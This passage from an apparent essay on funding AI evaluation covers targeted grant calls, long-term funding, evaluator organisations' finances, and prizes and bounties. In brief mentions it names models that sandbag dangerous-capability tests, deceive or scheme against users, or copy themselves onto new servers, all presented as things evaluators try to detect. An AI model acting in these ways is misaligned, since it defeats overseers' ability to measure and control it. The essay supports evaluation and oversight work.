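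The British study and the RoRI study do seem to disagree about how far research shifts during a grant. This may be partly because "targeted" covers very different programmes, as RoRI points out. A call for research on ageing leaves most biologists free to carry on as before, but a call for one particular type of battery is much more restrictive. RoRI's data also can't rule out a small extra shift. The two studies largely agree about the longer run, since neither found that targeted money moves researchers far and keeps them there.

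The Swedish result also makes the British one harder to interpret. Winners of thematic grants had all chosen to apply, and the unsuccessful Swedish applicants show that people who apply may shift their research even without the grant. The British comparison includes no unsuccessful applicants, so the extra shift that Madsen and Nielsen found could come from applying, from the money, or from an existing interest in the topic.

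### Whether the call matters more than the award

Judging from these studies, writing the call and attracting applicants probably affect topic choice at least as much as selecting winners. Of the four, only the Swedish study compares winners with losers, so this conclusion rests on one country and one funder. Money still matters, since hardly anyone would apply to a call without it.

If the guess is right, funders should put more effort into the text of a call than they usually do, because every serious applicant reads it and only a few get funded. But if drafting a long proposal draws people into a topic, an expression of interest that takes an hour to write will draw them in less. Coefficient Giving also said it would not usually give feedback at that stage, so most of the people it turned down learned nothing beyond what the call had told them.

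Getting scientists to change topic is also relatively easy. A rejected applicant can still write papers about AI and biology, but can't run a laboratory trial without a budget, so the award decides whether expensive research happens. These studies measured what scientists worked on, not how well they did it, so they don't show whether asking for construct validity produces valid tests.

A grantee's drift back to old interests matters more for a benchmark than for most research, because somebody has to keep correcting the benchmark's errors and replacing its tasks. If the grantee has returned to browser security, nobody may be left to do that. A paper on battery chemistry, by contrast, stays useful after its author moves on.

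No study of this kind exists for AI evaluation. Coefficient Giving could repeat the Swedish comparison on its own calls fairly cheaply, because it knows who applied, who was rejected and what they have published since.

### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals on 10 November 2023. *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) presented them as a way to build scientific understanding of what language models could do. The larger call was for benchmarks of agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser.

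The case for it started from a disagreement between experts who thought such agents would outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years and others who expected a modest technology with fundamental limits. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle this. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptics and worried experts had made the same forecasts for popular benchmarks while still disagreeing about the risk of catastrophe, so the scores they expected would give neither side a reason to change its mind.

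The call therefore asked for three properties, which it named "the three Cs". The first was construct validity, which was simplest to achieve by using tasks from a real profession. Second, the hardest tasks had to be consequential enough that a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do them would have a massive impact. One example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. In practice, the funder wanted at least some tasks that would take a typical expert a few hours or more. Third, scores had to rise on a continuous scale, for example through partial credit or a ladder of easier subtasks, so that researchers would have some warning before models mastered a benchmark.

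The call also excluded work on designing better agents, testing whether models refuse harmful requests, and measuring models' values. It excluded question sets for chatbots unless the researchers tested an agent on them. Grants would range from $300,000 to $3 million, including computing costs, and last six months to two years.

Most unusually, Open Philanthropy listed qualities that applicants could sacrifice. A benchmark didn't have to be cheap to run, objective to score or exactly reproducible, and it could have as few as ten or twenty tasks. This runs against the incentives that make benchmarks shallow, because a test that costs hundreds of dollars per task is unlikely to become popular. But results from so few tasks are imprecise. With ten pass-or-fail tasks, a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points either way, and with twenty tasks the margin is about 22 points.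 Partial credit narrows this somewhat. Giving up statistical precision for validity seems reasonable for noticing that something dramatic has happened, but bad for comparing two similar models.

### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million of grants. Nine grants from the call, including one made after it closed, total $11.2 million and give some idea of the mix. Five of these, worth $7.8 million, were for work on hacking: Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* ($2.94 million), *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* ($2.08 million), *University of Maryland LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* ($1.72 million) and *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* ($800,000), and a later award from its partner foundation, Good Ventures, *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* ($265,000).

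The other four grants paid for tests of professional skill. *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark* ($1.7 million) covers how well models can assess, replicate and conduct research. *University of California Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark* ($740,000) and *Cambridge in America Data Science Benchmark* ($518,000) cover ordinary technical work, and *Matthew Kenney Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* ($397,000) covers whether agents can speed up AI research. These nine grants account for less than half of the total, so the mix across the whole call may have been different.

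Government institutes soon used LAB-Bench and Cybench, which both came out of this call, in pre-release testing, and Coefficient Giving says evaluators have used other tasks from it privately. Most academic benchmarks never reach that stage. LAB-Bench is a question set, though, which is the format the funder was trying to move away from. Testers with a few days before a model's release may care more than the funder did about whether a test is easy to run.

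The benchmarks held up less well. By February 2025, fifteen months after the call opened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Coefficient Giving also concedes that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability. It doesn't test, for example, whether a model can find the kind of unknown software flaw that elite attackers use.

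The companion call invited almost any other research on what language models would do in the real world, including surveys and randomised trials. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after spending $2 million, part of which went to a panel of experts making forecasts. The funder spent about twelve times as much on benchmarks as on this call, which was the one suited to an uplift trial.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she was "pretty happy" with how the benchmark call turned out. She described it as by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical call the organisation had issued, and said much of her advice to applicants was that their tasks were probably still too easy. But she also said that with less effort per grant, she might have funded twice as much across ten areas. Several colleagues worked on the call part-time, and she suspects she might have been faster alone. A detailed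 call takes a lot of skilled staff time, which the $25 million doesn't include.

### The objection that benchmarks speed up AI

Developers can aim for high scores on a hard public benchmark. Before launching the 2023 calls, Cotra seriously considered that they might do harm this way. Better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their models faster. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but still thought it worth doing. It would convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities.

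Cotra was also worried about the unilateralist's curse. If any one of ten funders can launch a risky project alone, the project may go ahead even when the other nine think it harmful. As a check, she asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI whether the funding would be good or bad overall.

Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reports 30 replies. Eleven people were positive, fourteen leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 non-respondents had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But eleven of the 30 said they first felt torn, so support was softer than these figures suggest. The funder also chose whom to ask. Cotra tried to include different schools of thought, but everyone on the list already worked on AI risk, and people in a small field may hesitate to oppose one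 of its main funders.

The doubts of individual respondents are more useful than the totals. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said his view depended on how much frontier research on agents the grants would pay for. He thought fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably fine and a $5 million training run would be bad. The call excluded projects mainly about building better agents but allowed for the possibility that grantees might improve agents along the way, because a benchmark needs a reasonably good agent to provide the first scores.

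Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", worried instead that evaluations might well give a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do once they detected dangerous capabilities. A commenter on the 2025 call went further and argued that no useful decision could follow from tests like Cybench. Open Philanthropy replied that developers and governments already use such tests as one input, and that the tests must become harder and more robust before anyone relies on them. That reply concedes much of the criticism, but the need for better tests is also the reason for the call.

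Three years later, the mechanism behind the acceleration objection looks real, since developers compete on benchmark scores. The contribution of any one grant is much less clear, because developers also build many of their own tests and would have had benchmarks to compete on without Open Philanthropy.

The objection is also stronger for some grants than for others. Developers badly want their models to do software engineering and data science, so a good public benchmark for these skills is close to a free product test. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent, was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, since they contribute less directly to general progress. An uplift trial gives developers even less to train on, because its result is a difference between two groups of people. But some research on evaluation methods does carry the risk. A study of which prompts and tools raise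 scores most would help evaluators, and it would also help developers decide where to invest.

The 2025 call addresses part of this by favoring tests of specific dangerous abilities over tests of general skills, requiring authors to keep a representative set of questions private, and requesting guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets. The privacy rule makes replication somewhat harder.

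### The 2025 call and its lagging areas

Open Philanthropy launched the new call by early February 2025, with a deadline of 1 April and grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It covered harder benchmarks, the science of evaluation, and better access for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not develop).

The benchmark criteria were stricter than before. Every benchmark had to address a plausible route to global catastrophe, such as automated AI research or the ability to undermine human oversight. For hacking, the funder wanted tests of the entire "kill chain", the sequence of steps in a complete attack, with scores tied to what particular kinds of attacker can do. The funder also looked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, whereas in its 2023 call it had sought tasks that take a typical expert a few hours.

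The call was also stricter than its predecessor in some respects. Applicants had to follow good statistical practice and document how they had prompted and equipped each model. Human baselines remained a bonus, as did compatibility with Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

Under the science of evaluation, the call listed many of the questions that benchmark papers leave unanswered, such as whether results on cheap tests predict results on expensive ones, how much a score can rise with better prompts and tools, and whether a developer could secretly train a model to fail a dangerous capability test. The funder was also interested in uplift studies with novices and in bounties for anyone who beat the scores that companies report. On access, it asked what information an outside evaluator needs and whether a developer could prove a test result without revealing the model.

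A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff wrote in the post *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong proposals for benchmarks had come in. The staff member asked for more applications in the other two areas, which still had plenty of "low-hanging fruit".

This is what Myers's findings would predict. Many people already knew how to make benchmarks, and some had learned with the funder's own money after 2023. Far fewer had worked on cryptographic auditing or the statistics of agent tests. Other explanations are possible. Benchmarks are easier to publish, and an access project may need a developer's cooperation, which no grant can guarantee. Late applications may also have been spread more evenly across the three areas. Still, the call named all three areas and explained each at length, and researchers mostly proposed more of what they already did. A funder that badly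 wants the less popular work probably needs to give it a separate budget or seek out people to do it.

### What followed

There is little public information about what the 2025 call funded. One clear case is Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, a grant of $3.39 million over three years from June 2025. Dawn Song's team is building a test of the full kill chain, as the call requested. Three years is more than twice as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted, so the team will probably have to keep adding harder tasks for the benchmark to be useful in 2028.

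Some money for the lagging areas came through other channels. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois $615,000 for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a developer and an evaluator verify facts about a model without exposing its weights. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* attributes that grant to a separate call on AI governance. Kang had already received funding for hacking benchmarks in January 2024 and got more in April 2025, so at least one grantee from the first call stayed in the field, though perhaps Kang would have stayed without the funding.

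The larger awards don't appear to have come from a call for proposals. Good Ventures records a grant of $10.9 million over two years to OpenMined, a non-profit that builds secure environments in which outsiders can test a model without seeing its weights. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years for RAND, an American research institute, to develop evaluation methods and test systems for dangerous capabilities. Neither record mentions a call, and each grant was about twice the maximum offered in the 2025 call.

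By 14 April 2025 Open Philanthropy had stopped accepting applications to the evaluations call and was directing suitable proposals to the governance call, which also covered model evaluations. The governance call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that the organisation wanted to spend more staff time finding and filling gaps itself, though it expects to open more governance calls at some point.

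Coefficient Giving has meanwhile increased its spending. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. In one case it approved $10 million for a new institute twelve days after the first conversation. It says staff time is its main constraint, which makes a narrow call with hundreds of pages of applications to read less attractive than a large grant to a team it already trusts.

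Funding for evaluation has been part of this growth. Catherine Brewer, who drafted most of the 2025 call, and Luke Muehlhauser recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, partly to expand its benchmarking. The renewal also covers data work and new programmes on the economics of AI, but it is more than double what the funder gave Epoch AI over the previous four years and nearly three times what it spent on the whole 2023 benchmark call.

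## Long-term funding for researchers, organisations and training

Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI funds the organisation rather than a single project. Core funding like this leaves most decisions about what to study to the recipients, so the funder has to judge them well.

A team might want to find out whether AI models help amateurs with laboratory work. On an 18-month project grant, the team needs something to show by about month 12, when it applies for its next grant. A benchmark will be ready by then, but a laboratory trial may not be. With five years of funding, the team can run the trial and, if too few volunteers finish, run a bigger one. It can drop a benchmark that has become too easy for models without amending the grant. It can also hire an experienced laboratory manager, who would be unwise to leave a permanent job for a contract that ends in ten months.

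The security of long-term funding also lets a weak team carry on for longer. A funder that commits most of its budget to organisations it already knows has less to spend on newcomers.

### Room to fail

The standard example of long-term funding is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that supports biomedical scientists. According to the science blog Nintil, the institute renews more than 80% of its appointments, the median scientist is funded for 16 years, and anyone it drops gets two more years to wind down. Its first review is lenient and mainly checks that the scientist has started new projects with uncertain payoffs. By contrast, an ordinary NIH grant supports a specified project for a few years, and most applications for renewal fail. Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist, told MIT News that the leniency matters because "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure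 will not be punished."

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. It gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the institute's appointees. By its preferred estimate, an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The institute's scientists also took up newer topics, judging by the keywords on their papers, and were cited by a wider range of journals.

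They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because people who take bigger risks should have more failures as well as more hits. If the institute had simply picked stars and taken credit for them, they would have had more hits, but there is no obvious reason why they would also have had more failures.

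Nintil accepts that the institute's scientists did better but doubts that the money explains much of the difference. Before their appointment, they had published on average 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group. By the end of their careers, the ratio was 2.65. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for this head start using recorded facts such as publications and earlier grants, but these explained only 16% of the variation in whom the institute chose. The institute also interviewed its candidates and may have noticed things that aren't in any database.

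The blog compares this to picking fund managers. Among a hundred managers with excellent five-year records, some are skilled and others have been lucky, and the lucky ones soon fall back to average. If the institute's interviewers could tell skilled researchers from lucky ones and the economists could not do so from their data, the comparison group would contain more of the lucky ones. Its later decline would then look like a benefit of Howard Hughes money, and its output of top papers did decline. A simpler estimate in the same study, which Azoulay and colleagues consider less vulnerable to earlier trends, puts the gain in top papers at 43%, less than half the headline figure. The evidence on new topics is also weaker than it first appears, since the difference in the age of keywords is about ten days.

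The institute's money probably helped, but the 96% figure is hard to believe. The result also comes from a tiny elite, and Azoulay has said it isn't clear how well the model would scale.

NIH has a similar scheme, the Pioneer awards, which give selected scientists five years of generous and flexible money. In an evaluation of the first 35 or so winners, reviewed by Nintil, outside experts rated the winners' papers well above those of similar scientists on ordinary grants. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most comparisons, more total citations. About 80% of the people who missed out on an award pursued their idea at least in part anyway, much like the unsuccessful applicants in the Swedish study of calls for proposals.

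Total output is often the wrong goal for AI evaluation, because one trial that settles whether models help amateurs make a virus would be worth more than fifty question sets. This favours the Pioneer approach. But regulators also need routine tests of many models for many kinds of harm, and the cheaper grants look better for that work. Nobody can sensibly plan AI evaluation 16 years ahead, but the freedom to change topic that Howard Hughes gives researchers probably carries over, and evaluators need it more often than biologists do.

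### Money or time

Howard Hughes scientists get more money, time and freedom together, so their record can't show which of these matters. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated money from time by asking 4,175 American professors about an imaginary grant. They randomly varied the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow. The five options were riskier projects, faster work, less familiar topics, larger versions of current projects, and greater accuracy or reliability.

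In this experiment, longer grants encouraged risk only among people with secure jobs. A professor without tenure who spends seven years on a failed project may not have a job at the end of it, however patient the funder was. Most evaluators are in that position, since few non-profits offer anything like tenure. Longer grants also made professors care less about speed, but all these effects were small. Changing the size or length of a grant by 15 to 30%, about as far as funders usually go, moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

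Neither longer nor larger grants made professors more likely to choose accuracy, and only 17% chose it. Everyone had to pick exactly two options, so the other 83% may also value accuracy. But the result doesn't support the hope that evaluators would check the validity of their tests if they had more time.

Myers and Tham also estimated how much money researchers would give up for a longer grant. They model the value of a grant of size *A* and duration *D* as

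*v = α Aᵞ D¹⁻ᵞ*

where *α* is a scaling factor that differs between researchers and *γ* measures how much they care about money relative to time. They put *γ* at about 0.8, which makes a 1% increase in size worth about four times as much as a 1% increase in duration. With that value, a professor who has $1 million for five years would accept about $955,000 for six. On average, professors would give up roughly $50,000 for an extra year, which is less than it costs to employ most researchers for that year.

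The preference for larger grants over longer ones was strongest among researchers with expensive equipment, good access to other funders and little patience for delayed rewards. That describes many AI evaluators, who have large computing bills and whose results new models may make obsolete within a year. Long but small grants would probably attract people with low costs, such as theorists and question writers, and put off those who run trials.

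These are answers to a hypothetical question, and only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey completed it. But the respondents had publication and grant records similar to those of the rest, and no funder has run the experiment for real.

### When the money arrives a month late

Professors may undervalue stability because their own salaries are fairly safe. Their staff have much more to lose. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied university laboratories with an NIH grant that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and was renewed. In more than a fifth of cases, the new money arrived over 30 days late. They used tax records to compare what happened to staff in these laboratories and to staff whose funding never stopped.

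In laboratories that relied on a single grant of this type, a funding gap raised the chance that someone would stop working in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of almost 40%. The rise was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs, while professors' jobs were safe. Those who stopped working in the US were 90% less likely to publish in a given year, and about half of them seem to have left the country. Better offers from industry don't explain these exits, since staff who kept working in the US after a gap earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

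Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. The damage seems to happen early, when the laboratory head doesn't know whether the money is coming and staff start looking for other jobs. One laboratory head told the economists about a technician who had taken a new post by the time the grant came through.

Laboratories with more than one of these grants showed no effect, presumably because they could pay people from another grant. A second funder may therefore protect a team better than a longer grant from the first. Where there is no second funder, Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* proposes that NIH keep paying single-grant laboratories for up to six months after a grant expires and deduct the money from any renewal. These payments would have to be automatic, because even a short gap does the full damage and a laboratory that had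 to apply would lose people while it waited.

An AI evaluator whose salary stops can often get a job at an AI developer, while a postdoc may struggle to find another post, so a funding gap would hurt the evaluator less but might empty an evaluation team faster.

### Learning the trade

Training new researchers might be cheaper than persuading established scientists to change fields, because it reaches people before they have settled on a topic. The best evidence on whether the effects of training last comes from the Vietnam War.

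American doctors could then meet their military obligation by spending two or three years in NIH's own laboratories, and the programme drew many applicants who would otherwise never have considered research. One was Anthony Fauci, who later led the US government's infectious disease institute and thought that without the programme he would probably have become an ordinary doctor in New York. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) used rediscovered index cards to trace 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, and compared those who attended the programme with those NIH turned down after the interview.

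Attending the NIH training roughly doubled the odds of later taking a research-focused post. Over their careers, attendees published 92.7% more papers than non-attendees, or 67.7% more after adjusting for differences such as medical school and early publications. They continued to combine laboratory biology with the study of patients, as they had learned to do at NIH, and they went on to train more successful researchers of their own.

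The remaining difference may still partly reflect selection, because NIH's laboratory heads interviewed the applicants and wanted the most promising ones. The government's draft lotteries of 1969 to 1971 would have made selection partly random if doctors with unlucky numbers had been more likely to join the programme. But a doctor's number made no difference to whether he attended, probably because most had drawn it years earlier and had postponed service to study. The estimate therefore depends on the recorded differences being the ones that matter, as in the Howard Hughes study.

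If the effect is even half as large as it looks, the NIH programme was a very good use of two years. Training could do something similar for evaluation. Someone who spends two years with a team that runs human trials may carry on running them, just as NIH's trainees carried on combining laboratory and clinical work. But those doctors joined one of the best research centres in the world, and the draft had filled it with talented colleagues. AI safety fellowships are usually much shorter, and they have no draft to bring in talented people.

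The results these fellowships publish are mostly lists of successes. Apart Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, reports that its alumni have found jobs at organisations including METR and founded others, and that a paper on evaluations earned one of the top presentation slots at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The list comes from an appeal for donations and has no comparison group. Apart Research also picks its fellows from the best participants in its large weekend hackathons, so some of them would surely have found such jobs without the fellowship.

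It is unknown how much of a fellowship's apparent benefit comes from selection rather than training, but the NIH study gives some indication. Its comparison group had passed the same first screening as the attendees, and adjusting for recorded differences still removed about a quarter of the gap in publications. Comparing fellows with applicants in general would probably exaggerate the benefit of training by more than that. A fellowship that only identified good evaluators and taught them nothing would still save METR a lot of interviews, but a funder shouldn't pay as much for it as for one that teaches.

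Fellowships could measure their effect fairly cheaply. MATS, for example, which pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, could track the finalists it rejects as well as those it admits. Better still, a fellowship could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, since its selectors can't confidently rank them.

### How independent evaluators pay the bills

A trained evaluator needs somewhere to work, and the best-known independent organisations have found long-term money in quite different ways.

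METR is funded by donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and use them to monitor AI systems, with about $17 million going to METR. The Audacious Project is a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR also lists the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters, and it has accepted model access and free usage from developers. Having several donors gives METR some of the protection that a second grant gives a laboratory, although its published list doesn't show how much funding it would lose if its largest donor left.

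Epoch AI depends much more on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million of general support in October 2026. The second sum is almost exactly a third of the three-year renewal, which suggests that the money comes in annual instalments. Coefficient Giving has also given smaller amounts for specific purposes, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing.

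This looks a lot like a laboratory with a single, very large NIH grant, although Epoch AI does have other income. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* explains that the organisation writes private reports for clients, such as the British research agency ARIA, and publishes the data it collects along the way. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* also appealed for $3 million. That would have been a useful reserve in 2025, but it would cover less than two months of spending at the rate implied by the new grant.

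Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme against their users, has become more commercial. Its early funding included $2.18 million from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research General Support*), and it was still inviting donations in December 2024 (*Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024). In January 2026, it announced that it would leave the charity that had been handling its finances and become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its legal purpose, citing rapidly growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). A separate team is building products to sell, starting with software that monitors AI agents, and the company has adopted new governance rules to protect its mission.

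Sales could free Apollo Research from repeated fundraising. They could also shift its best engineers to customers' immediate demands, which is the short-term pressure that core funding is supposed to remove. The separate product team may limit this, but a company short of cash can reassign people.

### A laboratory inside government

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't have to ask donors for money. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that it has tested more than 30 frontier models. It has also used two years of results to produce its first report on trends in AI capabilities. A team on an 18-month grant could hardly have done that, because each new model has to be given tests comparable with those used on earlier models.

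Much of the institute's other work would be hard to pitch to a grant panel as an exciting project. Besides maintaining Inspect, it develops statistical methods for checking how reliable graders are. It has experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and has built a benchmark for early signs that models can copy themselves. It also supports outside researchers, partly through bounties and contracts.

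Beaumont describes the achievements of the institute he runs and gives no costs, so his review can't show whether a public laboratory is better value than grants to universities. Nobody has settled that question in medicine either, where NIH has run its own laboratories alongside its grants for decades. In 1965 a government committee complained that NIH was doing research that universities could do just as well. According to Nintil, later critics argued that civil-service pay made it hard to hire and keep leading scientists.

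The committee's complaint applies less to the British institute, which works with national security officials and tests models that few universities could access. The complaint about pay may apply more, since the institute competes with AI companies for staff.

Public money also comes with conditions. In 2025 the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and took on a narrower remit, which Beaumont welcomes. The new focus suits work on weapons and hacking. But the change shows that a government can redirect its laboratory quickly, while a donor who wants to redirect METR can only threaten to stop funding it.

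### Evaluation as infrastructure

Some people want to go further and fund evaluation permanently, more like a weather service than a research project. A report from RAND makes the fullest version of the argument. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and conclude that funders should stop looking for a definitive one. They should instead pay organisations outside the AI companies to keep writing new tests, guard a set of secret questions and track how models perform on real tasks over time. Some tests would get new questions every month. The report wants both government agencies and foundations to pay for this. (Language models drafted most of its text, with RAND's researchers directing and checking them.)

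FrontierMath supports this view, since Epoch AI still had staff to repair the benchmark when its errors came to light.

Evaluators have also begun to argue that testing a finished model just before release is too late. Apollo Research says that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need to work inside the companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) tells donors that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for detecting misalignment than assessments of one model at release. This work needs permanent staff. Apollo Research put six evaluators into a four-month pilot at OpenAI, and no organisation could recruit six people with the right skills for only four months.

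RAND's report names RAND among the organisations that deserve more money, along with METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. The recommendation may well be right, and these organisations know the work better than anyone, but all four would benefit from it.

The evidence from other sciences is also too weak to establish the case for long-term funding. The study of funding gaps shows convincingly that stable funding helps retain staff, and such funding may encourage risk-taking among scientists who were already exceptional. But Myers and Tham found no sign that longer grants make researchers more careful, and the Pioneer awards produced less per dollar than ordinary grants.

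Permanent funding could also protect the wrong organisations. Only a handful of groups have a record in evaluation, most of them a few years old, and a funder that commits to them now is betting that the best evaluators of 2030 already work there. The Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* discusses several studies in which each extra dollar given to an already well-funded scientist produced less than the one before. These studies show only a correlation, and they measure output by papers and citations. Still, they are consistent with the worry that the tenth million dollars for METR might achieve less than the first million for an unknown team. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that fixed investments, however sound, will not be enough if AI progress speeds up.

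Long-term funders also have to decide when to stop supporting a researcher. Lauer, an NIH official, worries about spending public money on unproductive scientists for years (*In Research, Time is as Important as Money*). One NIH institute addresses this by making its eight-year awards depend on a favourable review after five years. Carnehl and colleagues likewise recommend paying in stages to keep grantees productive.

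Five years is too long to wait for a review in AI, where an evaluator could spend most of that time updating a test that no developer or regulator uses. But an annual review that demands results would bring back the pressure to publish another quick benchmark. A funder could instead make the first review lenient, as Howard Hughes does. After 18 months, it could check whether the evaluator has started the difficult work, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt to replicate someone else's test, without judging whether that work has succeeded. The second review could be much stricter and check whether the results held up and whether anyone used them.

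## Prizes and bounties

Unlike a funder that gives an evaluator five years of support, a prize sponsor doesn't have to judge the evaluator before the work exists. It announces what it wants, lets anyone try and pays whoever succeeds, so an unknown team has the same claim on the money as METR. But the sponsor has to decide what counts as success.

### Paying only for success

Suppose a foundation wants tasks that test whether an AI agent can copy itself onto a new server. It could offer an inducement prize of $100,000 for the best set submitted by June, a bounty of $3,000 for every task that meets a published standard, or a recognition prize for good tasks that somebody has already built. In each case, people whose work fails bear the cost of that work.

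Entrants aim at whatever the judges reward, so an open contest with a poor judging rule encourages benchmark-chasing. If the judges reward the number of tasks submitted, they will get a lot of near-copies. If they favour tasks that current models fail, they will get some that models fail only because the instructions are unclear. A researcher on a grant who notices halfway through that the goal was badly chosen can change course, but a contest entrant who changes course will probably lose.

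*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review commissioned by Open Philanthropy, found no agreement among economists about when to choose a prize over a grant. Two rules of thumb in the policy literature are that prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but the path to it isn't, and problems that no market pays people to solve. The reviewers have fairly low confidence in these rules and could not trace the origin of some of them.

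A prize also needs plenty of people who might win it. The review describes an analysis of 10,000 software contests in which Boudreau and colleagues found that entrants tried harder when they had fewer rivals, but that larger contests did better on highly uncertain problems. Larger contests can do better because each extra entrant raises the chance that someone finds an outstanding solution. If each entrant has a 2% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten entrants and 87% with a hundred. Even if the competition discourages entrants enough to halve each one's chance, a hundred still have a 63% chance of producing at least one. On an easy problem, where any competent entrant has a 60% chance, three entrants have a 94% chance, and the effort of another 97 is mostly wasted.

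A contest that ran at Stanford University from September to November 2026 has most of what a prize needs. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, teams submitted programs that predict whether a particular AI system answered a particular benchmark question correctly. The organisers ran the programs on answers they had never released and gave each prediction a Brier score, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

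*B = (p − o)²*

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. A program that forecasts 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Because the honest forecast has the best expected score, even an entrant who cares only about winning has a reason to submit the honest forecasts the organisers want.

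The rewards are talks and authorship of a paper, and the top ten teams must publish their code. Good predictions might let evaluators test new models with fewer questions. But few goals in dangerous capability evaluation reduce to a number this neatly.

### What an entrant can expect to earn

An entrant's expected pay is the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it. If a bounty pays successful entrants £150 for each hour of work and 20% succeed, the expected pay is £30 an hour. If 3% succeed, it is £4.50 an hour, far below the British minimum wage.

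An engineer who could earn £150 an hour on an ordinary contract should ignore both offers, unless they have good reason to think they are much better than the other entrants. The people who do enter are more likely to have a salary from somewhere else, to want the sponsor to notice them, or to overrate their chances. Some will be able to produce an entry very quickly. With a reward of £7,500, careful work can pay less than a tenth as much per hour as quick work, even if it doubles the chance of winning. A careful team that spends 50 hours and has a 6% chance can expect £9 an hour, while someone who adapts an old benchmark in two hours and has a 3% chance can expect about £112 an hour.

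A sponsor can change who enters by screening designs before anyone builds them. Suppose the reward is still £7,500, the full work still takes 50 hours, and each entrant still has a one-in-five chance of being paid. If the design takes five of those hours and a quarter of designs pass, entrants work 16.25 hours on average, because only one in four goes on to the other 45. The expected reward is still £1,500, but that comes to £92 an hour instead of £30. If four in five of those who pass are eventually paid, they face 45 more hours for an expected £6,000, or £133 an hour. A good engineer might well carry on at that rate.

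Screening brings back some of the problems of grants. Reviewers have to judge proposals, and anyone with a language model can now write a plausible one in minutes. Reviewers may also reject the strange ideas that make prizes worthwhile. Kudymowa and colleagues also describe a study by Jeppesen and Lakhani of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform, which found that people were more likely to solve problems far from their own field. These outsiders may not write the kind of proposal that a specialist expects.

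### What prizes have done elsewhere

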